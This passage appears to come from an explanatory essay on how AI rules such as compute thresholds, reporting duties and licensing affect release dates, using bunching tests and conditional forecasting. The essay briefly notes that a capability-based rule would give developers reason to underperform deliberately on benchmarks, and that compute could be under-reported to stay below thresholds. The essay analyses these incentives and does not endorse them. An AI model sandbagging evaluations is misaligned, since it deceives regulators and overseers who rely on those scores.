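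Google's Bard shows how these explanations can overlap. When Google removed the waiting list in May 2023, it opened the chatbot in about 180 countries, none of them in the EU. The EU launch followed 64 days later, on 13 July. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google would have to postpone that launch because the company had not given it enough information. This is direct evidence that a regulator affected the date. However, on the day of the EU launch, Google also added more than 40 languages and opened Bard in Brazil, so part of the 64 days could have gone into that work.

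Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot website to users in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Britain kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, so the law's wording alone can't explain the ten-month gap. British regulators may have applied it differently, or Anthropic may have chosen to start with two large English-speaking markets. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have caused this gap or Bard's, because they did not apply until August 2025.

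Meta went further in September 2024 and refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU, though it did license the text-only versions there. It released both on the same day, so a general lack of interest in Europe can't explain the difference. Data protection is a more plausible explanation, since Meta was in a dispute with European regulators over training on users' posts and photos. Meta had also publicly blamed unpredictable regulation, but a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation.

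The release of GPT-5 is a small test of the AI Act itself. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for new models began, and European users got it at the same time as Americans. The duties therefore didn't stop a major developer from launching in both places at once. They could still have had an effect, because if OpenAI had delayed the model everywhere to finish the European paperwork, there would also have been no gap between the two launches.

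### Reporting rules

No established estimate exists of how either California's SB 53 or the EU duties changed release dates. The effect of SB 53 is hard to estimate because the law began to apply to every large American frontier developer on the same day, 1 January 2026, which left no similar group of companies for comparison. Only five months later, the June order and the suspension of Fable 5 changed the conditions for releases again.

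A reporting rule is also likely to have only a small effect on release dates. Large developers already published long safety documents with their models before the law required any, and much of the required report repeats them. If the rest takes an extra week to write, a developer can often write it while testing continues, without delaying the release.

An effect that small would be nearly impossible to find in release dates. Suppose a report delays each release by 5 days, and the time between a developer's releases has a standard deviation of 30 days for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the delay, a researcher would need about 565 independent releases before the law and another 565 after it. Frontier developers release a few dozen models a year at most. It would be more practical to ask developers when each model's report was finished and when everything else was ready.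 If the report was usually ready first, the requirement to publish it was probably not holding up releases.

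## What developers do at regulatory thresholds

Many AI rules apply only above a threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, or 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million of revenue in California. A developer near the threshold can change its plans to stay below it. Such changes might be visible in training compute even if the rule's effect on release dates is too small to detect.

For example, a laboratory might plan a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but stop at 0.95 × 10²⁵ to avoid the extra European duties. An analyst who tracks training compute would record a smaller run, so the law would change both the indicator's value and its meaning. Before the law, a run of 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP probably came from a laboratory that wanted a model of that size. Afterwards, it may come from a laboratory with spare chips, which could have its next model ready sooner.

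The revenue threshold probably has less effect on developers' plans. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review, so few companies would turn away customers to keep their revenue under $500 million. But the law uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in June faces the heavier duties from the following January and has a reason to release a model in December.

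### The bunching test

Bunching is an unusual concentration of cases just below a threshold. Economists developed the test for it using tax records, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes how it spread to other fields. Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes costs jump, and a kink if crossing it raises only the rate on each further unit, as with a higher income tax band. The compute thresholds are notches because one extra FLOP brings all the duties at once.

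*Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a study of Pakistani tax returns, explains how to measure bunching:

1. Sort the cases into narrow bins and count them.
2. Set aside the bins around the threshold that the rule may have affected.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins.
4. Extend the curve across the gap to estimate the counts without the threshold.
5. Compare the excess below the threshold with the shortfall above it.

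If nⱼ is the actual count in bin j and n̂ⱼ is the count on the curve, the excess mass B and the missing mass M are

B = Σ (nⱼ − n̂ⱼ), over the affected bins below the threshold,

M = Σ (n̂ⱼ − nⱼ), over the affected bins above it.

Here is an invented example with a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The four middle bins are the affected ones.

| Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Actual models | Models on the curve | Difference |
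|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 19 | 18 | +1 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 27 | 16 | +11 |
| 1.0–1.1 | 5 | 14 | −9 |
| 1.1–1.2 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 1.2–1.3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.3–1.4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

B and M are both 12, so it looks as though developers moved 12 models from just above the threshold to just below it. The curve has about 15 models per bin at the threshold, so 12 models are equivalent to 0.8 of a bin. Each bin is 10% of the threshold wide, so the response is as large as if every developer planning to exceed the threshold by up to 8% had cut back. If M had been 16, four models would be unaccounted for. Their developers might have cancelled them, or made them much larger once they had to comply anyway.

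Estimates of how strongly people respond to a threshold depend on an assumed curve of how many cases would have been near it without the rule, because nobody can observe that number. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows that at a kink, the same pile of cases is consistent with any positive responsiveness unless economists make assumptions about the curve. For self-employed married Americans, the usual method gives an elasticity of 0.77, meaning that reported income falls by 0.77% when the share of each extra dollar they keep falls by 1%. With weaker assumptions, the elasticity could be as low as 0.48. A notch gives better evidence because it also leaves a gap above the threshold, but the gap is clear only if people can hit their target exactly.

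A lack of bunching below a threshold doesn't prove that people had no reason to stay below it. Adam, Browne and colleagues (2020), in *Frictions and taxpayer responses*, found that fewer than a quarter of British employees bunched below certain notches, even where earning less would have given them both more after-tax income and more free time. Most couldn't easily change their hours or pay, or didn't know about the threshold. Company owners and the self-employed, however, bunched strongly at kinks in the income tax. An AI laboratory is probably more like a company owner than an employee because it can decide when to stop a training run, although it may have reserved the chips and promised customers a model months earlier.

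### Comparing models on either side

Economists also use thresholds in regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike. Suppose models just above 10²⁵ FLOP take 12 months to release and models just below take 9. If only chance had put them on different sides, the duties that apply above the threshold would account for the extra 3 months.

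The comparison fails when developers can choose which side of the threshold their models fall on. If the laboratories in the greatest hurry stay below it, part of the 3-month difference reflects their hurry, because they would have released sooner anyway. The comparison could also understate the delay the rule would cause for a typical laboratory, if those with small legal teams, which would take longest to comply, stay below the threshold.

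Bunching is a sign that this kind of sorting has happened. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) uses the bunching itself as evidence, with a comparison group to help estimate the curve. Even without sorting, a regression discontinuity estimate would apply only to models near the threshold, so it would be a poor estimate of the delay for a model with 100 times as much compute.

### Nvidia's chips for China

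Nvidia's response to the American export limits is clear without a statistical test, because one company designed the chips and their specifications are known. In October 2022, the US government began to require a licence for chips sold to China that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

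| Chip | Processing score | Data rate to other chips | Limit it was designed to stay under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | none |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | processing score of 2,400 (2023) |

Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's data rate by a third and leaving its processing power unchanged. It made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. In October 2023, the US government dropped the data-rate test and added tighter processing limits, including one at 2,400 for many chips and others based on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. It had the H100's full data rate and faster memory than the original H100. The licence requirement that stopped H20 sales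 in April 2025 targeted those two features.

An analyst who only counted Nvidia chips going to China would have missed the drop in computing power per chip. In raw arithmetic speed, 1,000 H20s are worth about 150 H100s, so an order for 1,000 chips in 2024 implied a much smaller training run than the same order in 2023. The H20 is more competitive at answering users' questions, which often depends more on memory speed. A large H20 order could therefore be a sign of growing use of existing models rather than plans to train a big new one.

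### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law imposes much heavier requirements on firms once they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and drawing up a formal plan before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer than expected above.

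They combined the pile with a model of how firm sizes would be distributed without the law, and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the resulting welfare loss is 3.4% of national income, but it would be only 0.9% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. The pile can show that firms avoid the threshold, but the size of the economic loss depends heavily on an assumption about wages that can't be tested with the pile.

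Some of the firms may also have changed only the headcount they reported. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the drop at 50 employees was much weaker in payroll data than in tax filings. An AI developer could similarly stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by leaving part of its training out of the reported total. The model's capabilities and release date would not change, but the compute figure in an analyst's database would be too low.

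### Whether AI developers bunch

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for AI models, and there are very few models to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

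Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, 25 of them with numerical estimates. Nine of these are between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵. Near the higher line of 10²⁶ FLOP, four are between 0.5 and 1 × 10²⁶, and only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is between 1 and 2 × 10²⁶. Very large training runs were rare at the time, so we would expect fewer models at each higher level of compute even without bunching below the line.

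The list can't be used for a test at 10²⁵ FLOP because it leaves out models below that line. Epoch AI mentions several that came close, including Llama 3 70B, Yi Lightning and the video model Meta Movie Gen. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These models might fall just below the European legal threshold only because of standard model sizes. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

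Self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan also favored round numbers, and almost 60% of those in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* reported their income in even thousands. Because the tax thresholds were round numbers too, the study estimated how much of the bunching at each threshold was due to rounding by looking at similar round numbers that weren't thresholds. For AI, an analyst could check whether 70-billion-parameter models were just as common before developers knew the European threshold.

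Errors in the compute estimates make bunching even harder to see. Epoch AI's method for estimating compute from benchmark scores put Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, wrongly placing it above the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the method's errors, which average a factor of 2.2, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then of ten models trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five would appear above the threshold. Only two or three would appear between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the range where an analyst would look for bunching.

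Growth in compute also makes the curve harder to estimate. Epoch AI's main projection is that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from matching a fixed threshold to being 21 times larger in two years. The number of models near 10²⁵ FLOP would change a lot over that time even without a law, so models from before the law are only a rough guide to the right curve. Avoidance is also more likely among smaller developers once the leading models are far above the threshold.

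A fall in compute near a threshold isn't evidence of avoidance by itself. Better post-training explains the fall in GPT-5's training compute without any motive to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP. When OpenAI released the model, the federal order with that threshold had been revoked and California had not yet passed SB 53.

The European Commission could get more accurate figures from the notices that developers must send it. Those notices cover only models above the threshold, but a bunching test also requires data on models just below it. The Commission would therefore have to ask developers for compute figures for models from, say, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP upwards.

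### Capability that the threshold doesn't count

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold without giving up much capability. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to do this and suggest how regulators could respond to each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Raises performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
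| Reusing a model to help train another, as in distillation | Cuts the compute needed by up to about 10 times | Allow for that saving when applying the threshold |
| Expanding a trained model and continuing its training | Cuts the compute needed by 20–76% | Allow for that saving when applying the threshold |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual for each answer | Cuts the training compute needed by about 100 times | Take compute for answering into account |

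The figures are rough because they come mostly from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. Some of the proposed corrections could also apply to models that should fall below a threshold. Suppose a developer distils a model using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when training it from scratch would have taken 4 × 10²⁴. A regulator who assumed a tenfold saving would count it as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

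Developers pay for the compute behind every answer, which limits how much they can use. Using more makes sense for a few difficult problems but could be far too expensive for a free chatbot. Developers have nonetheless been moving compute from pretraining to post-training and longer answers, because this improves their models. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts the compute used to answer questions. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore be much more capable than one trained with the same amount used to be, even if no developer is trying to avoid the law.

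Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already argued for using training compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. This is a more modest use of compute than measuring danger, and easier to defend. De Mooy likewise wants any trigger to serve as a screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

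A 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed, would also have covered models likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, as judged by standard benchmarks. A developer could not have escaped that rule by training more efficiently. But the developer might not have known whether the rule applied until late in training, and would have had a reason to score badly on those benchmarks. An analyst using benchmark momentum as an indicator would then have had to work out whether low scores reflected slow progress or deliberate underperformance.

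### Models of the developer's choice

Game theory offers a rough guide to which developers would change their plans because of a threshold. In a hypothetical case, complying with the rules above a compute threshold costs $20 million. One developer expects a model at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to earn $50 million more than a model just under the threshold, so it complies. Another has planned a model at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would earn only $5 million more, so it reduces its training compute to stay under the threshold. A third expects its model to earn $15 million in total and has no use for a smaller one, so it releases nothing.

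In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find similar choices in a game about open-source models. A developer picks an openness level between 0 (no release) and 1 (fully open), and pays a regulatory cost if the level is below a legal threshold. Its best choice may be exactly the threshold, which would produce bunching there. It may also be to stay almost closed and pay the cost. With everything else equal, doubling the threshold doubles the cost required to make such a developer comply. If the threshold and the cost are both too high, the developer withholds the model.

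*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a legal minimum instead, such as a required level of safety. The developer of a general-purpose model may ignore the minimum in its planning or do just enough to meet it. The paper gives no simple condition for when the developer switches between the two, so an official would have to calculate the payoff from each, which requires knowing the developer's costs and share of revenue. Neither of these models covers compute thresholds or estimates how many real developers would respond.

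New releases can also lead officials to change the rules. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulated markets where AI systems bargain, negotiate and persuade on people's behalf. After 43–53% of new model releases, the regulator's existing market rules were no longer the best choice. These were simple two-player games, but the American chip limits changed in a similar way after Nvidia designed chips to fit them. When a threshold keeps moving, analysts have little time to collect evidence on how developers behave around it.

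### What developers disclose

A reporting rule can change the data behind an indicator even if developers train the same models. It may make compute figures more accurate, or lead developers to publish less. Developers were already disclosing less for other reasons before President Biden's executive order set the first American compute threshold in October 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-3's training compute in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

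According to Epoch AI, 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 have a known figure for training compute. Coverage has improved since 2010, with the number of notable models that have a known figure growing by 18% a year and the total number of notable models by 12%. Coverage is much worse for the largest models. Of the 33 on the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI took only one figure, Inflection-2's, directly from the developer's announcement, and it marked only nine estimates as high-precision.

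The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers revised their questions between the two editions, so some of the drop may come from a harder test. The EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, but we can't tell from these scores whether the law contributed to the decline.

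California's reports may help outside analysts less than expected, because the law doesn't require a compute figure. A report suggests that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the developer published it voluntarily. In Europe, developers must include training compute in their technical documentation, but they give it to the authorities on request and don't have to make it public. Officials could therefore end up with better data than before, while outside forecasters have less.

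Legal risk is one reason a developer might publish less. Large developers in California can be fined for materially false statements about their compliance, so a lawyer may advise against volunteering technical details. A company might also replace a long research paper with the shorter report that the law requires. Both are plausible, but nobody has a good estimate yet of how often either happens.

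Better data can make an old forecasting formula wrong too. Suppose each doubling of compute is associated with a release 2 months sooner, but the errors in analysts' estimates vary as much as true compute does. A line fitted to the estimates will show only 1 month per doubling, because half of the variation in them is noise. If a new rule makes developers publish exact figures, a line fitted to those figures will show 2 months. A test for a structural break would find a change on the day the rule began, even though the rule changed no release dates.

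An analyst can check for this by continuing to estimate compute the old way for a year or two after the rule takes effect. If the old estimates still give 1 month per doubling and the published figures give 2 months, the change came from the data. This works only if developers keep publishing the benchmark scores and technical details that the old estimates used.

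## Forecasts conditional on a rule

No licensed American releases exist to study, but a government considering a licence can ask experts to forecast when a laboratory's next model will come out if Congress passes a licensing law this year, and when it will if Congress doesn't. Bettors can make the same forecasts in a prediction market. An official might then subtract one date from the other and treat the difference as the law's effect.

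Sarma and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of question. They want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, so that the forecasts are relevant to actual choices. But a forecast of what happens "if the law passes" also reflects whatever led Congress to pass it.

### An incident before the vote

Suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI incident this year. Congress passes the licensing law with probability 0.8 if there is an incident and 0.2 if there isn't. Laboratories take 10 months to release their next model without an incident and 16 months with one, because they test more after an incident. The licence adds 1 month in either case.

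Congress passes the law half the time, and 80% of those cases follow an incident. A forecaster who knows all this will give these answers:

- With a licence: 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 11 = 15.8 months.
- Without a licence: 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.2 months.

The two forecasts differ by 4.6 months, although the licence adds only 1 month to a release. The other 3.6 months come from the incident, which adds 6 months and is 60 percentage points more likely in cases where the law passes. Both forecasts are correct, so even a perfect record of conditional forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake of treating the whole difference as the licence's effect.

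The official could also get the direction wrong. If the incident were instead a sudden technical advance, after which releases take 6 months rather than 10, and the other numbers stayed the same, the forecasts would be 7.8 months with a licence and 9.2 without. The licence would then appear to bring releases forward by 1.4 months.

The early release of a powerful model can also cause the law, by alarming Congress. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives a similar example in which Tesla's falling share price might get Elon Musk fired. Asking about a dismissal next week and the share price in six months removes that problem. Likewise, a question about licensing should cover only releases after the vote. This doesn't remove the effect of an incident that happens before both the vote and the releases.

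### Asking a better question

The official could ask for separate forecasts with and without an incident. With an incident, the forecasts would be 17 months with a licence and 16 without. With no incident, they would be 11 and 10. Averaging these using the overall 50% chance of an incident gives 14 months with a licence and 13 without, which is the correct difference of one month.

This works only if the official thinks of the incident in advance and defines it well. If Congress is more likely to act after a grave incident than a minor one, and grave incidents delay releases more, some confounding remains within the category. Each extra condition also makes a forecast harder to check. The probability of an incident with no licensing law afterwards is only 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that the 16-month forecast can't be checked.

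The official could instead ask about an imposed change: "Suppose a coin toss, unrelated to anything in AI, made licensing compulsory tomorrow. When would the next model come out?" A forecaster with the beliefs above should answer 14 months, and 13 months if the coin landed the other way. This is the question the official wants answered, but the coin toss never happens, so nobody can score the answers or reward the better forecasters. Some respondents may also picture an incident when they read "licensing". Asking for their reasons would help the official spot this.

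The official could instead wait until the eve of the vote. By then everyone knows whether there has been an incident, and the gap between the two forecasts is 1 month whether or not one has occurred. The economist Robin Hanson has long recommended this for betting markets. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he attributes the bias to decisions that use information released after traders set the price. His remedies are to announce the timing of the decision just before it is made and to let people with inside information trade.

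Both remedies are hard to apply to a law. A bill goes through several votes and a signature, any of which can be postponed at short notice, as the signing of the June order was. Members of Congress may also vote on the basis of classified briefings, and letting them bet on what they heard would be hard to defend. Without their information in the market, traders learn something from the vote itself. In Dynomight's example, a US no-fly zone over Ukraine would raise traders' forecasts of nuclear war partly because it would suggest that the president was ready to take other risks too.

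A forecast on the eve of the vote also comes late, because laboratories may already have reacted to the expected law.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson repeats an idea from his 2006 article. A government commits to rolling two dice. If both show one, it flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Otherwise it decides in the usual way. Traders forecast what would happen if the dice came up double one and the coin chose the licence, and if the coin rejected it instead. AI incidents don't affect the dice or the coin, so the chance of an incident is 50% in both cases and the forecasts are 14 and 13 months respectively. However, double ones come up an average of once in 36 rolls, and the market refunds every bet otherwise, which gives traders little reason to study the question.

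Under Hanson's less demanding proposal, a system that uses market prices to help decide which policies to adopt would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. In the incident example, this would hardly help by itself, because in most cases without a licence, Congress still wouldn't have wanted one. The forecast without a licence would rise only from 11.2 months to about 11.4. A reader's comment under the post suggests adding a separate forecast for the random rejections. That forecast would be 14.8 months, since 80% of those cases follow an incident. Subtracting it from the 15.8 months forecast with a licence gives the correct effect of 1 month.

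Random choice also deals with the problem that forecasters may lie. In a decision market, people forecast the result of each option before somebody picks one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the manager can score only forecasts about the person hired and the expert has no correction to make to B's. The expert earns more by pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improvement in A's forecast.

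Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule prevents this kind of manipulation if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be every forecaster's best policy only if each option has some chance of being picked, and even then only for forecasters who consider one prediction at a time. Their simplest method divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of adopting a licence. If it adopts the licence, it multiplies the scores of the licence forecasts by 20. The multiplier offsets the 5% chance, so a forecaster expects the normal score for a licence forecast, the same as for the alternative, and gains nothing by influencing the choice.

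The organiser's largest possible loss grows in the same way. At a probability of 1% the multiplier is 100, and the potential loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this risk to a third party. Insurance doesn't solve the political problem that a random draw could require a legislature to adopt a law it had just rejected.

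### Can conditional markets guide policy?

Hanson proposed in 1999 that markets of this kind should advise decision makers, and he soon named the application to government futarchy. Dynomight objects that the markets' prices give P(Y | R), while decision makers need P(Y | do(R)). *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, had made the same argument.

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that the problem would remain even if the market price settled the decision and officials' private knowledge no longer mattered. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

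Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads than coin B. But someone who buys coin B for 80 cents makes 20 cents if other traders discover that it always lands heads, and gets the 80 cents back if they discover that it never does. Traders will therefore pay more for coin B, the worse coin. Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market, where the organiser revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders bid coin B well above coin A.

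Hanson agrees that those prices were badly biased, but points out that they came before the information and the decision. Once traders knew which kind of coin B was, the prices were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close without warning on any day, so the bias would last until it closed. Hanson's solution is to hold a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

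Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix a market that cancels bets when the price ends up too low. Suppose two traders agree about what will happen if their bets stand but disagree about what would happen if the market cancelled them. They should pay the same price for a contract because their disagreement never affects anyone's winnings, so the price can't reflect their different beliefs about the policy.

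Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that decision makers' hidden information can seriously distort prices, and Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics. They disagree mainly about how easily a government can meet the conditions for a causal reading. Hanson also argues, using examples about dismissing a chief executive, that the bias rarely makes the worse option look better.

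That may be enough for a company board choosing between only two options. An official weighing a licence's drawbacks against its benefits also needs to know how long the delay would be, and in the incident example the market's estimate would be more than four times the true delay. Hanson's conditions could suit an agency that decides on a published date using public evidence. Dynomight's caution seems more appropriate for an act of Congress.

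### Conditional forecasts about AI

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a workshop on AI policy in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a pause in AI development. On average, five or six people answered each question. Metaculus has also run paired questions on its website. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters.

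| Source | Condition | Outcome | Forecast if the condition holds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop | A policy by 2027 restricting language models' access to their own programming interfaces (APIs) | AI agents repeatedly improve the software that runs them | 67% | 90% without the policy |
| Metaculus workshop | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | US limits on training compute by 2025 | 30% | 10% otherwise |
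| Metaculus website | A language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | A developer pauses training because of a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% if no model passes |
| METR | AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | AI progress speeds up threefold before 2029 | 20.5% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) | 20% and 8% with no condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Language models reach several hypothetical capabilities | Yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 1.5% (experts) | 0.3% baseline |

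None of these forecasts is about a release date under a licence, and only the first is conditional on a rule. Metaculus read that one causally, concluding that people who worry about self-improving agents could have a large impact by making the policy more likely. The second row gives reason to doubt that reading, because participants thought a catastrophe would triple the chance of compute limits, and it might well do the same for API restrictions. The 23-point gap would exaggerate the policy's effect if a catastrophe also made laboratories wary of such agents, but understate it if the agents had caused the catastrophe.

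The participants' reasons are sometimes more useful than their percentages. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with compute limits and 51% without. Some said that limits would stop the leading laboratories from racing ahead, which is a claim about what the limits would cause. An official can examine that claim even if the 17-point gap is confounded.

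The website question is about whether a pause would follow a capability, so it doesn't show how a pause would affect later releases. No model met the condition in time, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast without scoring it. Most forecasts conditional on unlikely rules will also go unscored. Metaculus users recently gave a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. If they are right, a forecast of releases under that treaty has a 5% chance of being scored.

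METR's survey also used a capability as a condition. Superforecasters' risk forecast rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI systems could do month-long projects, but those systems wouldn't necessarily cause the extra 10 points, because their arrival would also be evidence that progress was already faster than expected. Participants learned little from the condition that AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected this by 2027. A condition that people expect will barely change a forecast, however large its effects. If Congress were 99% certain to pass a licensing law, the forecast assuming it passes would be almost the same as the overall forecast, even if the law delayed every model by a year. An official should therefore compare the forecast assuming the law passes with the forecast assuming it fails.

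The epidemic study comes closest to estimating the effect of a rule. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that experts lowered their forecasts almost to the baseline when they considered mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders along with safeguards on AI models. If the experts assumed the same model capabilities in both forecasts, a difference in capabilities can't explain the drop. The result is still an expert judgement about the combined measures, and a country might adopt them after a scare that also changed the risk.

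In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland puts the median date for AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding at mid-2032. This "all-things-considered" forecast isn't conditional on any rule, so it shouldn't be read as the date to expect without regulation. In the incident example, the overall forecast is 13.5 months, but releases would take 13 months on average if Congress could never pass the law.

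The project's model is more useful for causal questions than that single date, because readers can change its parameters. A reader who lowers compute growth and changes nothing else is making the kind of intervention Pearl's do-operator describes, though only inside the model. The reliability of the result depends on the equations, and the developers acknowledge that many of the parameter values are intuitive guesses. The model also covers only capabilities, not release dates.
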